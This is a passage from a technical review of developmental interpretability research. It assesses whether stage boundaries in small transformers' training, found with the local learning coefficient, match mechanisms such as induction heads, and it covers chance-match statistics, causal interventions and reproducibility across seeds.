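The best match is at step 900. The bigram score measures how far the model's predictions are from bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another in the training set. The score reaches its minimum around step 900, only 0.3 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) above the lowest possible value. Until then, the model also makes almost no use of its positional embedding, the parameters that encode a token's position in the text. Setting them to zero barely changes the loss before step 900 but raises it increasingly afterwards. Predictions of common sequences of three or four tokens, such as the pieces of "Python", start to improve at about the same time. Hoogland and colleagues think their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens may have made the pause at step 900 more prominent, because pairs of tokens are rarer in a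 larger vocabulary.

The induction circuit, in which a previous-token head in one layer feeds an induction head in a later layer, forms during LM3 and LM4. Over both stages, two first-layer heads attend increasingly to the preceding token. During LM4, the prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads rise, and the model begins to predict better late in a text than early in it. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) follows the circuit on a map of tokens, where induction patterns separate from the other tokens as the circuit emerges. It adopts the earlier identification of LM3 and LM4 as the circuit's stages, so it adds a second view of the mechanism but does not retest the stage boundaries.

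Saying that a change happened during a stage is a much weaker claim than saying it happened at a boundary. Every change in a training run falls in some stage, and LM1 and LM2 alone take up two-thirds of the log axis between steps 100 and 50,000. A measurement supports a boundary only if it starts changing, stops changing or reverses direction near it. The bigram minimum supports the boundary at step 900, and the rise in prefix matching supports the one at step 8,500. The boundary at step 6,500 has weaker support, because some first-layer heads had already begun attending to the previous token during LM2. Support for the boundary at step 17,000 depends on how sharply the induction measures level off there.

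### The regression model

The second transformer, with about 52,000 parameters, learned to solve small regression problems. Each sequence contained up to eight examples of an input vector x and a number y, where y was a weighted sum of the entries of x plus noise. The weights differed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to work them out from the earlier examples. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 500,000 steps with a batch size of 256. The learning rate rose linearly to 0.003 at step 250,000 and then fell linearly.

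| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Change found by other measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns to predict values near zero, whatever the context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples in the context |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalization weights shrink to zero |
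| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Same changes continue; the shrinkage spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None |

Because the hidden weights average zero across sequences, zero is the best prediction for a model that ignores the context. The average squared prediction falls to its minimum of 0.1 slightly after the end of LR1. The model then develops the ability to learn from context in LR2. The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are also clearly visible in the loss, so a researcher could have found them without the LLC.

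In LR3 and LR4, the model keeps improving on typical inputs while many weights in its final layer normalization, a step that rescales the activations, shrink toward zero. This gives a possible reason for the LLC to fall, as well as a time when it should. Suppose a network lost one of the dimensions that feed a layer with 64 outputs. Sixty-four parameters would stop mattering, and since each had contributed 1/2, the LLC would fall by 32. The observed fall of 44.1 in LR4 is of the same order. Hoogland and colleagues treat arguments like this only as a source of intuition, because the real weights get close to zero without reaching it and other causes may contribute. Still, an account that correctly predicted the direction and size of a change in the LLC would be much less likely to be right by chance than one that matched only its timing.

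The learning rate schedule makes this model's later stages harder to interpret. The learning rate peaks inside LR4, and the LLC falls on both sides of the peak, then rises a little in LR5 as the rate comes down. Lau and colleagues found lower LLCs at higher learning rates in ResNet18, so the schedule could be contributing to these changes. It can't be the only cause, because the learning rate was also rising during LR2, when the LLC climbed by 149. But we cannot tell from timing alone whether the weights would have shrunk in the same way at a constant rate.

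### Where the match breaks down

No significant change accompanies the last stage of either model. This gap is serious for the language model, because its last stage, LM5, covers 66 per cent of the training steps and the loss fell almost as much as it did in LM4. The model must have been learning something that the chosen measurements missed. There may be less to find in LR5, the other model's last stage, because the loss fell by only 0.029.

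The fall in the LLC during LM3 is also unexplained. If a lower LLC means a simpler model, as Hoogland and colleagues suggest, the model became simpler while it was building previous-token heads. They mention interactions between heads as a possible reason. The fall is small, but it recurs in runs with other random seeds, so it is probably not noise in the estimate.

Hoogland and colleagues' one-layer language model makes it harder to attribute the falling LLC in LM3 to the induction circuit. Like the two-layer model, it minimizes its bigram score, begins to use positions and improves on the same short sequences at step 900. But in the one-layer model, step 900 is the second LLC boundary. The LLC drops between the first boundary, at about step 400, and the second, for reasons that Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate. As in LM3, a visible bump in the loss follows the drop. A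 one-layer model can't build an induction circuit, which needs heads in two different layers, so a falling LLC followed by a bump in the loss is not a reliable sign that one is forming.

A mechanism also may not have a single date. The K-composition score, which is computed from the weights alone, measures how strongly a later head bases its attention on an earlier head's output. By this measure, the two future induction heads begin to connect with first-layer heads near the start of LM2, soon after step 900. Their prefix-matching scores rise only in LM4, after step 8,500. A researcher could therefore report that the circuit agrees with the detector's first boundary by using K-composition, or with its third by using prefix matching.

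A mechanism can also change without a detected stage boundary. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes an intermediate stage in which the roles of the attention heads overlap, as shown by the matrices that control where each head attends and what it copies. A researcher who placed boundaries only at the peaks and troughs of the relevant measures would not have defined that stage.

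### Other measurements of the same runs

For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with two statistics of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and its trace adds up the curvature in all directions. Unlike the LLC, both statistics depend on steepness. At the minimum, w₁² + w₂² has a trace of 4 and 100w₁² + w₂² has a trace of 202, but both have an LLC of 1. The trace is also the same whether a parameter enters the loss as a fourth power or has no effect on it. It is 2 for both w₁² + w₂⁴ and w₁², while the LLC is 3/4 for the first and 1/2 for the second.

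The curvature and the LLC both rise in the first part of LR2. From about step 20,000, the curvature falls while the LLC keeps rising. Both fall in the first part of LR3, and the curvature begins to rise again at about step 120,000. The Hessian statistics therefore show only one of the four LLC boundaries, presumably the one at step 126,000, which is close to the curvature's second change of direction.

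Hoogland and colleagues argue that this favours the LLC because the most sharply curved directions dominate the Hessian statistics and hide the finer degeneracy. They may well be right, but the scoring assumes that the LLC boundaries are correct. The curvature's turn at step 20,000 could also count as a boundary by the test of agreement in time, because the model's use of later examples in the context stops improving at around step 23,000 and its embedding of the inputs starts to lose a dimension in the second half of LR2. The LLC's growth slows at that point, but the detector places no boundary there. A fair comparison would need a list of changes compiled without looking at either curve.

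In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, the first version of the study, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a second detector. They recorded the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at each checkpoint, reduced them to the three directions in which they varied most, and looked for special points in the resulting path, such as sudden turns. They found two in the language model, at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the LLC boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. The boundaries at 900 and 8,500 had no matching point. In the regression model, they found a point at each of the first three boundaries.

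This is useful support because the second detector uses outputs instead of the loss around a parameter setting. But the support is limited, since a random walk can also produce such turns and both detectors respond to anything that changes the model's predictions. The first version of the paper presented the measurements of structure and behaviour as validation that the stages "are genuine". The journal version drops the second detector and says that the stages and the changes "roughly coincided".

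### How often chance produces a match

Most of the language-model analysis used a checkpoint every 100 steps, from step 100 to step 50,000. This range spans 2.7 decades, where a decade is a factor of ten. If a researcher accepts a match whenever a measurement turns within 0.1 decade of a boundary, the accepted range runs from 21 per cent below the boundary's step number to 26 per cent above it. Each boundary then has a window 0.2 decades wide. The four windows together cover 27 per cent of the log axis, allowing for the overlap between those around steps 6,500 and 8,500.

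A measurement unrelated to the LLC, whose turning point is equally likely to fall anywhere on the log axis, will therefore match a boundary about a quarter of the time. With two such measurements, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.73² ≈ 0.46 (0.51 if the four windows didn't overlap). The table gives the chances for more measurements and for a tolerance half as wide.

| Unrelated measurements tried | At least one match, ±0.1 decade | At least one match, ±0.05 decade | All match, ±0.1 decade |
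|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% | 27% |
| 2 | 46% | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | 79% | 55% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 95% | 80% | under 0.001% |

One match out of five measurements is very weak evidence, while five out of five would be strong. A narrower tolerance helps, but checkpoint spacing limits how narrow it can be. The checkpoints on either side of step 900 are at steps 800 and 1,000, each about 0.05 decades away.

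The choice of time axis makes little difference. If an unrelated measurement is equally likely to turn at any step, instead of anywhere on the log axis, its chance of a match is 28 per cent. The starting point matters more, because counting from step 10, the first saved checkpoint after training begins, adds a decade to the log axis and cuts the share covered by the windows to 19 per cent. Real measurements probably don't turn at uniformly random times. If most turn in the middle of the log axis, where three of the four boundaries lie, chance matches will be more common than the table shows.

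These figures also hold only if each measurement has one date. A rising score could be dated by its start, its steepest point or the point where it levels off. If these three dates were independent, a researcher who chose among them after seeing the boundaries would match an unrelated score to a boundary up to 60 per cent of the time. The three dates of a real curve are related, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 27 per cent.

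A researcher could remove this freedom by fixing the measurements, the dating rule and the tolerance before looking at the LLC curve. The number of attempts would then be known, and misses would count along with matches. The researcher would also have to decide in advance whether the induction circuit begins when its heads connect in the weights or when their attention changes. This would not rule out a common cause, but it would let the researcher calculate how likely a match would be by chance.

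Hoogland and colleagues worked in the other order. They describe their validation as a search for changes that accompany the stages, and such a search can involve any number of attempts. But some of their choices were largely settled beforehand. They copied the two-layer architecture from earlier work to compare results, and they took the prefix-matching score from Olsson and colleagues, so nobody designed it to fit the LLC curve.

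We can estimate roughly how often their best matches would occur by chance. The three changes at step 900 count as one, because predicting longer sequences requires the model to use positions. The starts of LM3 and LM4 give two more dates, for previous-token attention and prefix matching. If all three dates were independent and fixed in advance, they would all match by chance about 2 per cent of the time at a tolerance of 0.1 decade. But the last two belong to the same circuit, and counting them as one event leaves two matches, which would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The dates were not fixed in advance, so the true figure is probably higher. The timing evidence for the language model is suggestive, and strongest at step 900.

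### Several metrics turning together

Some researchers rely on agreement among measurements without first using a detector to find a boundary. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter transformer to predict the next character in a collection of Shakespeare's text. They ran five random seeds, generated text at successive checkpoints, and counted a generated word as correct if it occurred in the training text. They report that several metrics changed together between steps 230 and 250, although the loss curves stayed smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. Two statistics of how words were distributed through the text also changed abruptly. Hong and Hong conclude that this agreement "rules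 out metric artifacts".

The argument requires independent metrics, but these come from the same generated text. The two statistics are especially closely linked. Hong and Hong cut the text into windows of 21 words, count the correct and incorrect words in each, and compute the index of dispersion, which is the variance of the count divided by its mean. The index is 1 for events that follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model of independent random events, and lower for events that are more evenly spread. They report that the index for correct words fell from near 1 to well below it, while the index for incorrect words rose from well below 1 to near it, and they interpret this flip as a sign of reorganization.

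Arithmetic alone produces the same flip. Every word in a window is either correct or incorrect, so the two counts always add up to 21 and have the same variance. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct words has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p). The index of dispersion is then

1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect words.

As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the index for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the index for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. These changes require only that the model spell more words correctly, however gradually. The other statistic, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a Poisson distribution, follows the same pattern, because counts in a fixed window are close to Poisson when the events are rare but not when they are common.

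A brief drop in the share of correct words would explain only part of what Hong and Hong observed during the transition. It would push the dispersion of correct words back towards 1, as they found, but under the simple formula it would also lower the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they saw rise. The rise could be explained by correct words arriving in clumps. There may therefore be a real change in how the words are arranged, but the only evidence for it is one unexpected combination of two linked statistics.

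The way the text was generated could also make a gradual change look sudden. The paper lists greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next character. Suppose the two most probable characters after "y" are "o" and a space. If the probability of "o" slowly rises from 0.49 to 0.51 and overtakes that of the space, the output switches from a space to "o" every time that context comes up. Word length, vocabulary and error counts can then jump even though the probabilities and the loss change smoothly. Measuring the probabilities directly would show whether this happened.

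The "same narrow window" is also wider than the phrase suggests. Hong and Hong usually put the transition at steps 230 to 250, but they also describe step 300 as approaching it, say that step 350 corresponds precisely to it, and date the faster growth of the correct vocabulary to steps 250 to 400. Steps 230 to 400 cover 28 per cent of a 600-step run, about the same share as the four windows in the language-model calculation.

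A common cause outside the generated text is harder to assess because the paper doesn't report the optimizer, the learning rate or its schedule. It also uses "steps" and "epochs" interchangeably, although an epoch normally means a full pass through the training data. The text has about 1.1 million characters and the model reads 128 at a time, so with a batch size of 64, for example, one epoch would take about 134 steps. A typical learning-rate warmup might have been ending if the transition came after 250 steps, but would have been over long before if it came after 250 epochs, or about 33,500 steps. Comparing the five seeds can't show whether the schedule was the cause if all five runs used the same one.

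A schedule change can move several metrics at once. In the one-parameter example of a schedule artefact, cutting the learning rate lowers the average loss, the variance of the parameter (from 0.111 to 0.010) and the average squared update size (from 0.044 to 0.0004). All three change at the same step in every repeat of the run, although the solution stays the same.

A real change in what the network has learned can produce the same kind of agreement. Gopalani and Hu found that during the loss plateau, their small transformers repeat themselves and their internal representations of different tokens become too similar. When they intervened directly on the attention patterns, the length of the plateau and the severity of both symptoms changed significantly. This suggests that attention is a shared cause, which the timing of the curves could not have established.

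## Experiments that block or move the mechanism

Even if induction heads form exactly at the boundary, they may not cause it. An earlier change might cause both, or the heads might form only because of some other change that the boundary marks. More timing measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

An intervention can test whether a mechanism produces the boundary of a detected stage. The experimenter prevents the mechanism from forming, delays it or brings it forward, keeps the rest of the training the same, and measures the curve again. If the mechanism produces the boundary, the boundary should vanish when the mechanism is missing and otherwise move with it. A boundary that moves is better evidence than one that vanishes, because many kinds of damage can flatten a curve, but few would shift the boundary to the time when the mechanism now forms.

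In an ablation, researchers switch off part of a saved checkpoint, usually an attention head, and measure what gets worse. This only shows that the checkpoint relies on the head, not that the boundary depended on the head forming, because the rest of the network has had time to adapt to the head's presence.

### Giving one-layer models induction heads

The best-known stage boundary, the formation of induction heads, was also the first to be tested with a full set of interventions. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. They scored in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grows from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 while induction heads form, then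 stays roughly constant. The loss curve has a bump during the same period, the only part of training where the curve is not convex, meaning that its fall speeds up instead of slowing down. One-layer models have no bump, form no induction heads and gain little in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues themselves raise a rival explanation. The window might be when a network learns to combine heads in different layers, which would make many mechanisms possible at once, including induction heads.

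To test the link, they changed the architecture. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. An induction head needs keys that carry information about the preceding token, and a previous-token head in an earlier layer normally supplies it. The "smeared key" architecture supplies it directly, by replacing the key at position j with a mixture:

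k′ⱼ = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁.

Each head has its own trainable number α, which the function σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is close to 0, the head compares the current token with the one before each candidate position. Induction requires this comparison, so the model can then perform induction with only one layer.

The one-layer model with smeared keys goes through the transition, but an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way does not. The two-layer model with smeared keys goes through it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model. The one-layer result also weakens the rival explanation for small models, since a one-layer model has no second layer of heads to combine. Olsson and colleagues trained only one- and two-layer models with smeared keys, so extending the argument to larger models is an extrapolation.

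The ablations in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" show that in small attention-only models, induction heads produce almost all in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. The evidence is less clear for models that also have MLPs, the layers that process each token separately, because attention and MLP layers could produce in-context learning together. For the full-scale models, the researchers had no ablations and only about 15 checkpoints per run. They grade their evidence as follows.

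| Models | Induction heads contribute | Induction heads contribute most |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 layers, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| 1–6 layers, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| 4–40 layers, 13 million to 13 billion parameters | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Later ablations supply some of the missing evidence for larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports switching off every induction head in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters while they learned in context to predict synthetic sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance and the largest got much worse, while switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports more mixed results from removing only the strongest induction head in small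 open models. Removing it clearly affected copying in three of them but had little or no effect in the GPT-2 family, and removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage. Both studies ablated models after training, so they test what induction heads do but not the training boundary.

### The learning rate in the induction-head experiments

In their main text, Olsson and colleagues reject the training schedule as an explanation because the transition window doesn't appear to match any planned change in learning rate or weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights). But according to their training details, the learning rate in the small models rises for the first 1.5 billion tokens, so this warmup ends inside the transition window of about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

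The one-layer models had the same warmup, but only the one with smeared keys went through the transition, so the end of warmup can't produce the bump by itself. It might still affect when the bump appears.

In the same runs, the training program reduced weight decay at about 5 billion tokens, and the loss curves of all the small models bend slightly at exactly that point, whatever their architecture. A sensitive enough detector would report a boundary there. Unlike the induction bump, this bend doesn't depend on whether a model can form induction heads.

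### Fixing part of the circuit during training

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tests which parts of an induction circuit the transition depends on. The networks are given two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and must then output the label for one of those characters. The labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so the answer has to come from the context. The networks have two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs, and the learning rate and batch size are constant.

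At first, the network learns to choose between the two labels it has just seen, which gives an accuracy of 50 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among all five possible labels. Accuracy stays at 50 per cent for a while, then rises abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads form.

Singh and colleagues clamped chosen activations (the intermediate values that the network computes), fixing them to what a perfect version of one part of the circuit would produce. The clamp stayed on throughout training while the other parts learned normally. They kept only one second-layer head in these runs, so that only one induction head could form.

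| Clamped throughout training | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a transition of about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Copying that token forward, matching, copying the label | Much the same |
| Whole previous-token step | Matching, copying the label | Sharper transition, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | Previous-token step, matching | Short plateau, then about 50,000 iterations |
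| Previous-token step and copying the label | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying the label | Smooth exponential fall |

The sudden transition thus appears only when the network still has to learn at least two of three sub-circuits together: the previous-token step, matching the current token to an earlier one, and copying the label. Most earlier work focused on matching and treated copying as easy.

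A toy model shows why. Singh and colleagues use three vectors that must multiply to the right result, but single numbers are enough to see the effect. Let the loss be (1 − abc)²/2. Gradient descent then changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc(1 − abc),

with time measured in units of one over the learning rate. While b and c are small, a barely moves, and the same holds for each of the others, so the loss stays on a plateau. If someone fixes b and c at 1, the rate becomes 1 − a. This is largest at the start, and the plateau disappears. When all the free numbers start at 0.1, the product reaches one half at time 9.1 with nothing fixed, 2.3 with one number fixed and 0.6 with two. The case with one number fixed is the same equation that governs a single mode of a deep linear network.

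Changes to the data moved the transition as this account predicts. With more character classes, the whole network made the transition later, and clamping showed that matching had become slower to learn while copying had not. More labels also delayed the transition, but because copying had become slower to learn. Someone who saw only the two loss curves would find a later boundary in both and could not tell the causes apart.

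Clamping also exposes a weakness in using saved checkpoints to track a mechanism. Singh and colleagues inserted a perfect matching pattern into each checkpoint of an ordinary run and measured the remaining loss. Copying seemed to emerge in its own sudden transition, but in the clamped run, with the other parts in place, the network learned it smoothly. In ordinary training, progress on copying depends on the other parts, so its curve bends when theirs do.

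Their ablations also show that a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a head is unimportant, because other heads can compensate for its loss. In a fully trained network with all eight second-layer heads, removing any head but the strongest hardly changes accuracy, and removing the strongest lowers it by only about 1 percentage point, even though that head alone reaches 98 per cent. With the other seven removed during training, each second-layer head could still learn the task, but later than the full set did, so the extra heads make the boundary occur earlier but are not necessary for it.

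### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

Researchers can control whether induction heads form by changing the model's architecture, but most mechanisms can't be controlled this way. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) instead added a term to the loss to discourage or encourage a mechanism in BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides.

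The mechanism is syntactic attention structure, in which some of BERT's attention heads come to link words that are grammatically connected, such as a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues measured it by the share of words for which these heads pick out the correct grammatical partner. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right when it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

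They located each onset with a simple detector, which takes the point where a curve bends most sharply upward:

break = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f is the measurement and Δ is a fixed number of steps. In ordinary runs the loss drops steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention jumps at the start of the drop, and BLiMP accuracy bends upward later in the same drop. Warmup has ended by step 10,000, well before either. The transitions also remain when distance travelled by the weights replaces the step count on the horizontal axis.

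The added term is λ times the attention between grammatically connected words, measured in the strongest head for each pair. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
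| Syntactic attention penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the penalty is applied throughout training, neither onset is clearly visible. The loss falls gradually instead of steeply and ends 0.25 higher. Ordinary training raises BLiMP accuracy 24 points above guessing, and the penalised models still gain 17, so they keep about 70 per cent of the measured ability. This supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. The size of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, because the standard errors on the two accuracies are 0.02 and 0.03. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalised model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it lost.

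More syntactic attention doesn't produce more grammatical ability. Rewarding it improves the loss early on, but makes the final loss much worse and leaves BLiMP accuracy unchanged. In 25 ordinary BERT models that differ only in random seed, the amount of syntactic attention is unrelated to BLiMP accuracy. These results fit a threshold, where a model needs some syntactic attention but doesn't benefit from more. If so, comparing ordinary runs would not reveal the dependence, because they are all past the threshold.

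The best support for the causal claim comes from Chen and colleagues releasing the penalty at different points in training, which moved the onset of syntactic attention. A brief penalty made the onset earlier and stronger, while a longer one made it later and weaker. The onset of grammatical ability still followed that of syntactic attention. A general loss of quality from the penalty wouldn't explain this order.

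### What else an intervention changes

Any of these interventions could affect a boundary by making training easier or harder in general. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, for example, the effect of supplying the mechanism depended on how they supplied it. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token hardly changed learning, but forcing all eight to do so slowed it severely. They also copied the first layer's weights from a trained network and held them fixed. The second layer then learned much faster if the two networks had started from the same initial parameters, although every donor network had a working previous-token step.

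A control intervention can separate the effect of blocking a mechanism from the effect of reducing the training signal. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model with the Pythia settings, but left out the loss at every token that an induction head could have predicted by copying. This removed 31.7 per cent of the training signal, which might by itself have stunted the model, so they trained another model without the loss at the same number of randomly chosen tokens. At step 5,000, both this control and an ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence with about 94 per cent accuracy, against 13 per cent for the model without the copying signal. The reduction in training signal therefore did not by itself explain the lower accuracy.

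Chen and colleagues rely instead on their penalty being narrow, though they concede that it might act on something closely associated with syntactic attention. The matching control for their experiment would be an equally strong penalty on attention between randomly chosen pairs of words.

A second difficulty is that another mechanism may take over. With syntactic attention penalised, the loss of the BERT models broke downward at about 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues find signs that the models were using more distant context instead, since their predictions improved first when they could see long stretches of text. One boundary had disappeared and a different one had appeared, but a researcher with only the loss curve might report that the boundary had moved from 20,000 steps to 6,000. The earlier timing shows that this is a different boundary, because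 suppressing a mechanism shouldn't make its boundary come sooner. The new break falls inside warmup, but warmup can't be the whole cause, because the ordinary models had the same warmup and broke later.

When one mechanism is blocked, another can take over without any retraining. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) switched off the heads that copy text token by token, and the models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have repeated word for word. The models already had other heads that copy whole words by meaning. A test that scored only the general meaning of the output would have shown little effect.

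Finally, a boundary that survives may mark a different change from the one being studied. Şahin and colleagues followed two kinds of in-context learning, copying and what they call abstractive tasks, where the answer is not in the prompt. For example, a model might have to give "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads might drive both, partly because some induction heads in their 13-billion-parameter model also matched words across languages.

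Without the copying signal, the usual in-context learning score no longer rose suddenly. Ability on the 34 abstractive tasks still emerged at about the same time as in the ordinary model, so it did not depend on the sudden transition, even though the two coincided in ordinary training. When the prompts never contained the answer, final accuracy was higher than in the ordinary model, at 22.1 per cent against 15.1.

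Şahin and colleagues then recomputed the score using only tokens that copying couldn't predict, and found no sudden shift in the ordinary model either. The boundary in the usual score therefore mostly reflects a change in copying. Their intervention weakened induction heads without eliminating them. One head of 128 still scored above 80 per cent on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and that one head formed gradually. So the experiment shows that abstractive learning can happen without the abrupt transition, but not that it can happen without induction heads. The main comparison uses one seed per condition, though two further seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends.

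### Interventions on boundaries found by a detector

Few studies block or move a mechanism and then check whether a detector's boundaries change. Most of these studies use detectors that track a single score, like the one Chen and colleagues applied to BERT.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, marked a phase boundary wherever accuracy rose by more than 0.025 within 100 steps. Their small transformer was given four labelled items and a new item to label, and had to infer which of several labelling schemes applied. In the first phase it did not use the context, in the second it used only the labels in the context, and in the third it linked each item to its label.

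To check their account of the middle phase, they masked the attention patterns of the other phases during training and compared the resulting accuracy with theory. With two labelling schemes, the new item has two possible labels. If one of them already appears in the context, it belongs to another item, so the other must be correct. With K classes and as many labels, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the model has to guess. Their formula then simplifies to

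accuracy = 1/2 + 2/(K − 1),

which gives 79, 63 and 56 per cent for 8, 16 and 32 classes. The trained models matched these values almost exactly. This is good evidence about what the network does on the middle plateau, but the network doesn't need that plateau to reach the final phase. With 128 or 256 classes, it skipped the middle phase and went straight from the first to the third.

Minegishi and colleagues also found that with two attention heads per layer instead of one, the boundaries disappeared from the accuracy curve, but the network's attention patterns still changed abruptly. When an intervention removes a boundary from one curve, researchers therefore also need to measure the mechanism directly.

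For the LLC, the closest experiment is in *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), which used the architecture and training set of the two-layer language model with five LLC stages. Wang and Murfet first estimated each token's susceptibility, which measures how strongly an attention head's effect on the loss would respond if that token counted slightly more in the training data. They used these estimates to identify the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit, mainly those in repeated sequences. They then retrained the model with the loss on these tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, four times for each setting.

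At a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. At 2 and 4 they formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores, and at 4 the model often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. Wang and Murfet mainly report head scores and susceptibilities, so it is unclear whether the LLC boundaries at steps 8,500 and 17,000 also moved. If those boundaries mark the induction circuit, they should come earlier at a weight of 4 and disappear at 0. The boundary at step 900, where the model has learned which token tends to follow which, should stay roughly where it was. It would serve as a control within each run, because a general change in learning speed would move it too.

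The choice of data would matter in such a test, because the LLC depends on the data as well as on the network. In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet took 15 trained networks that classify strings of brackets and estimated the LLC of each on the original data and on two altered datasets. The estimates differed between datasets, although the parameters were identical. The reweighted language models would therefore need LLC estimates on the same data as the original run. But a checkpoint trained on a reweighted loss will generally be further from a minimum of the original loss, and the theory of the LLC covers only minima. Estimating the LLC curve under both losses would show whether the stage boundaries depend on the choice of loss.

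## Reproducibility across random seeds and data orders

Researchers can check stage boundaries by training the same network again with another random seed. This check is much more common than blocking a mechanism, because it doesn't require knowing what the mechanism is or how to interfere with it. If the detector finds the same boundaries again, researchers usually count that as evidence that the stages are real.

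Two runs can match in whether a stage occurs, where it comes in the order of stages, when it starts, and which parts of the network it involves. Suppose induction heads form after previous-token heads in both runs, but two form at step 8,500 in the first run and one forms at step 12,000 in the second. The runs match in occurrence and order but differ in timing and components.

### What differs between runs

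It matters whether a repeat run changes the initial parameters, the data order or both, because a boundary that moves only when the data order changes may depend on a particular stretch of data. Most repeat studies, including those by Hoogland and colleagues and by van der Wal and colleagues, can't show this because they change both at once. In the Pythia runs, each seed also produces sequences that appear in no other run, because the training program shuffles documents before packing them into sequences.

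Van der Wal and colleagues also released six runs of the 160-million-parameter model, three meant to vary only the data order and three only the initial parameters. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these runs to study how much different kinds of text contribute to learning over the course of training, and found that data order may matter somewhat more than initial parameters.

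*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked the earliest checkpoints from that comparison and found that the three runs with supposedly new initial parameters had the same initial parameters and data order as the original model. They should have been copies of it, yet by the end of training, their parameters were about as far from the original's as those of the runs with a different data order. Something other than the seed caused this difference. To attribute a difference to the initial parameters, a researcher therefore also needs to know how much two runs with the same seed differ.

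The same difficulty affects a larger experiment. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combined ten sets of initial parameters with ten data orders and measured how well each model generalized after further training on a narrower task. A seed's original score was barely correlated with how well its initial parameters did with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial parameters (0.02). These results suggest that the combination matters more than either part, but each combination was run only once, so the experiment can't distinguish an effect of the combination from variation that no seed controls.

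*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that the two factors had about equal influence on how small models handle unfamiliar inputs, while neither affected accuracy on familiar ones. None of these comparisons measured when stages begin or end. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) comes closer by training Pythia models on randomly ordered text and on three orderings by linguistic difficulty. It used a hidden Markov model to identify states in training and found the same sequence of states under all four orderings, but the Pythia models spent different lengths of time in each state depending on the ordering.

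### Repeat runs of small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained both of their small transformers with five seeds. For the language model, the detector found stages LM1 to LM4 in every run. In three of the five runs, it also subdivided the noisy last stage, LM5. For the regression model, all five stages appeared in all five runs, with very little variation.

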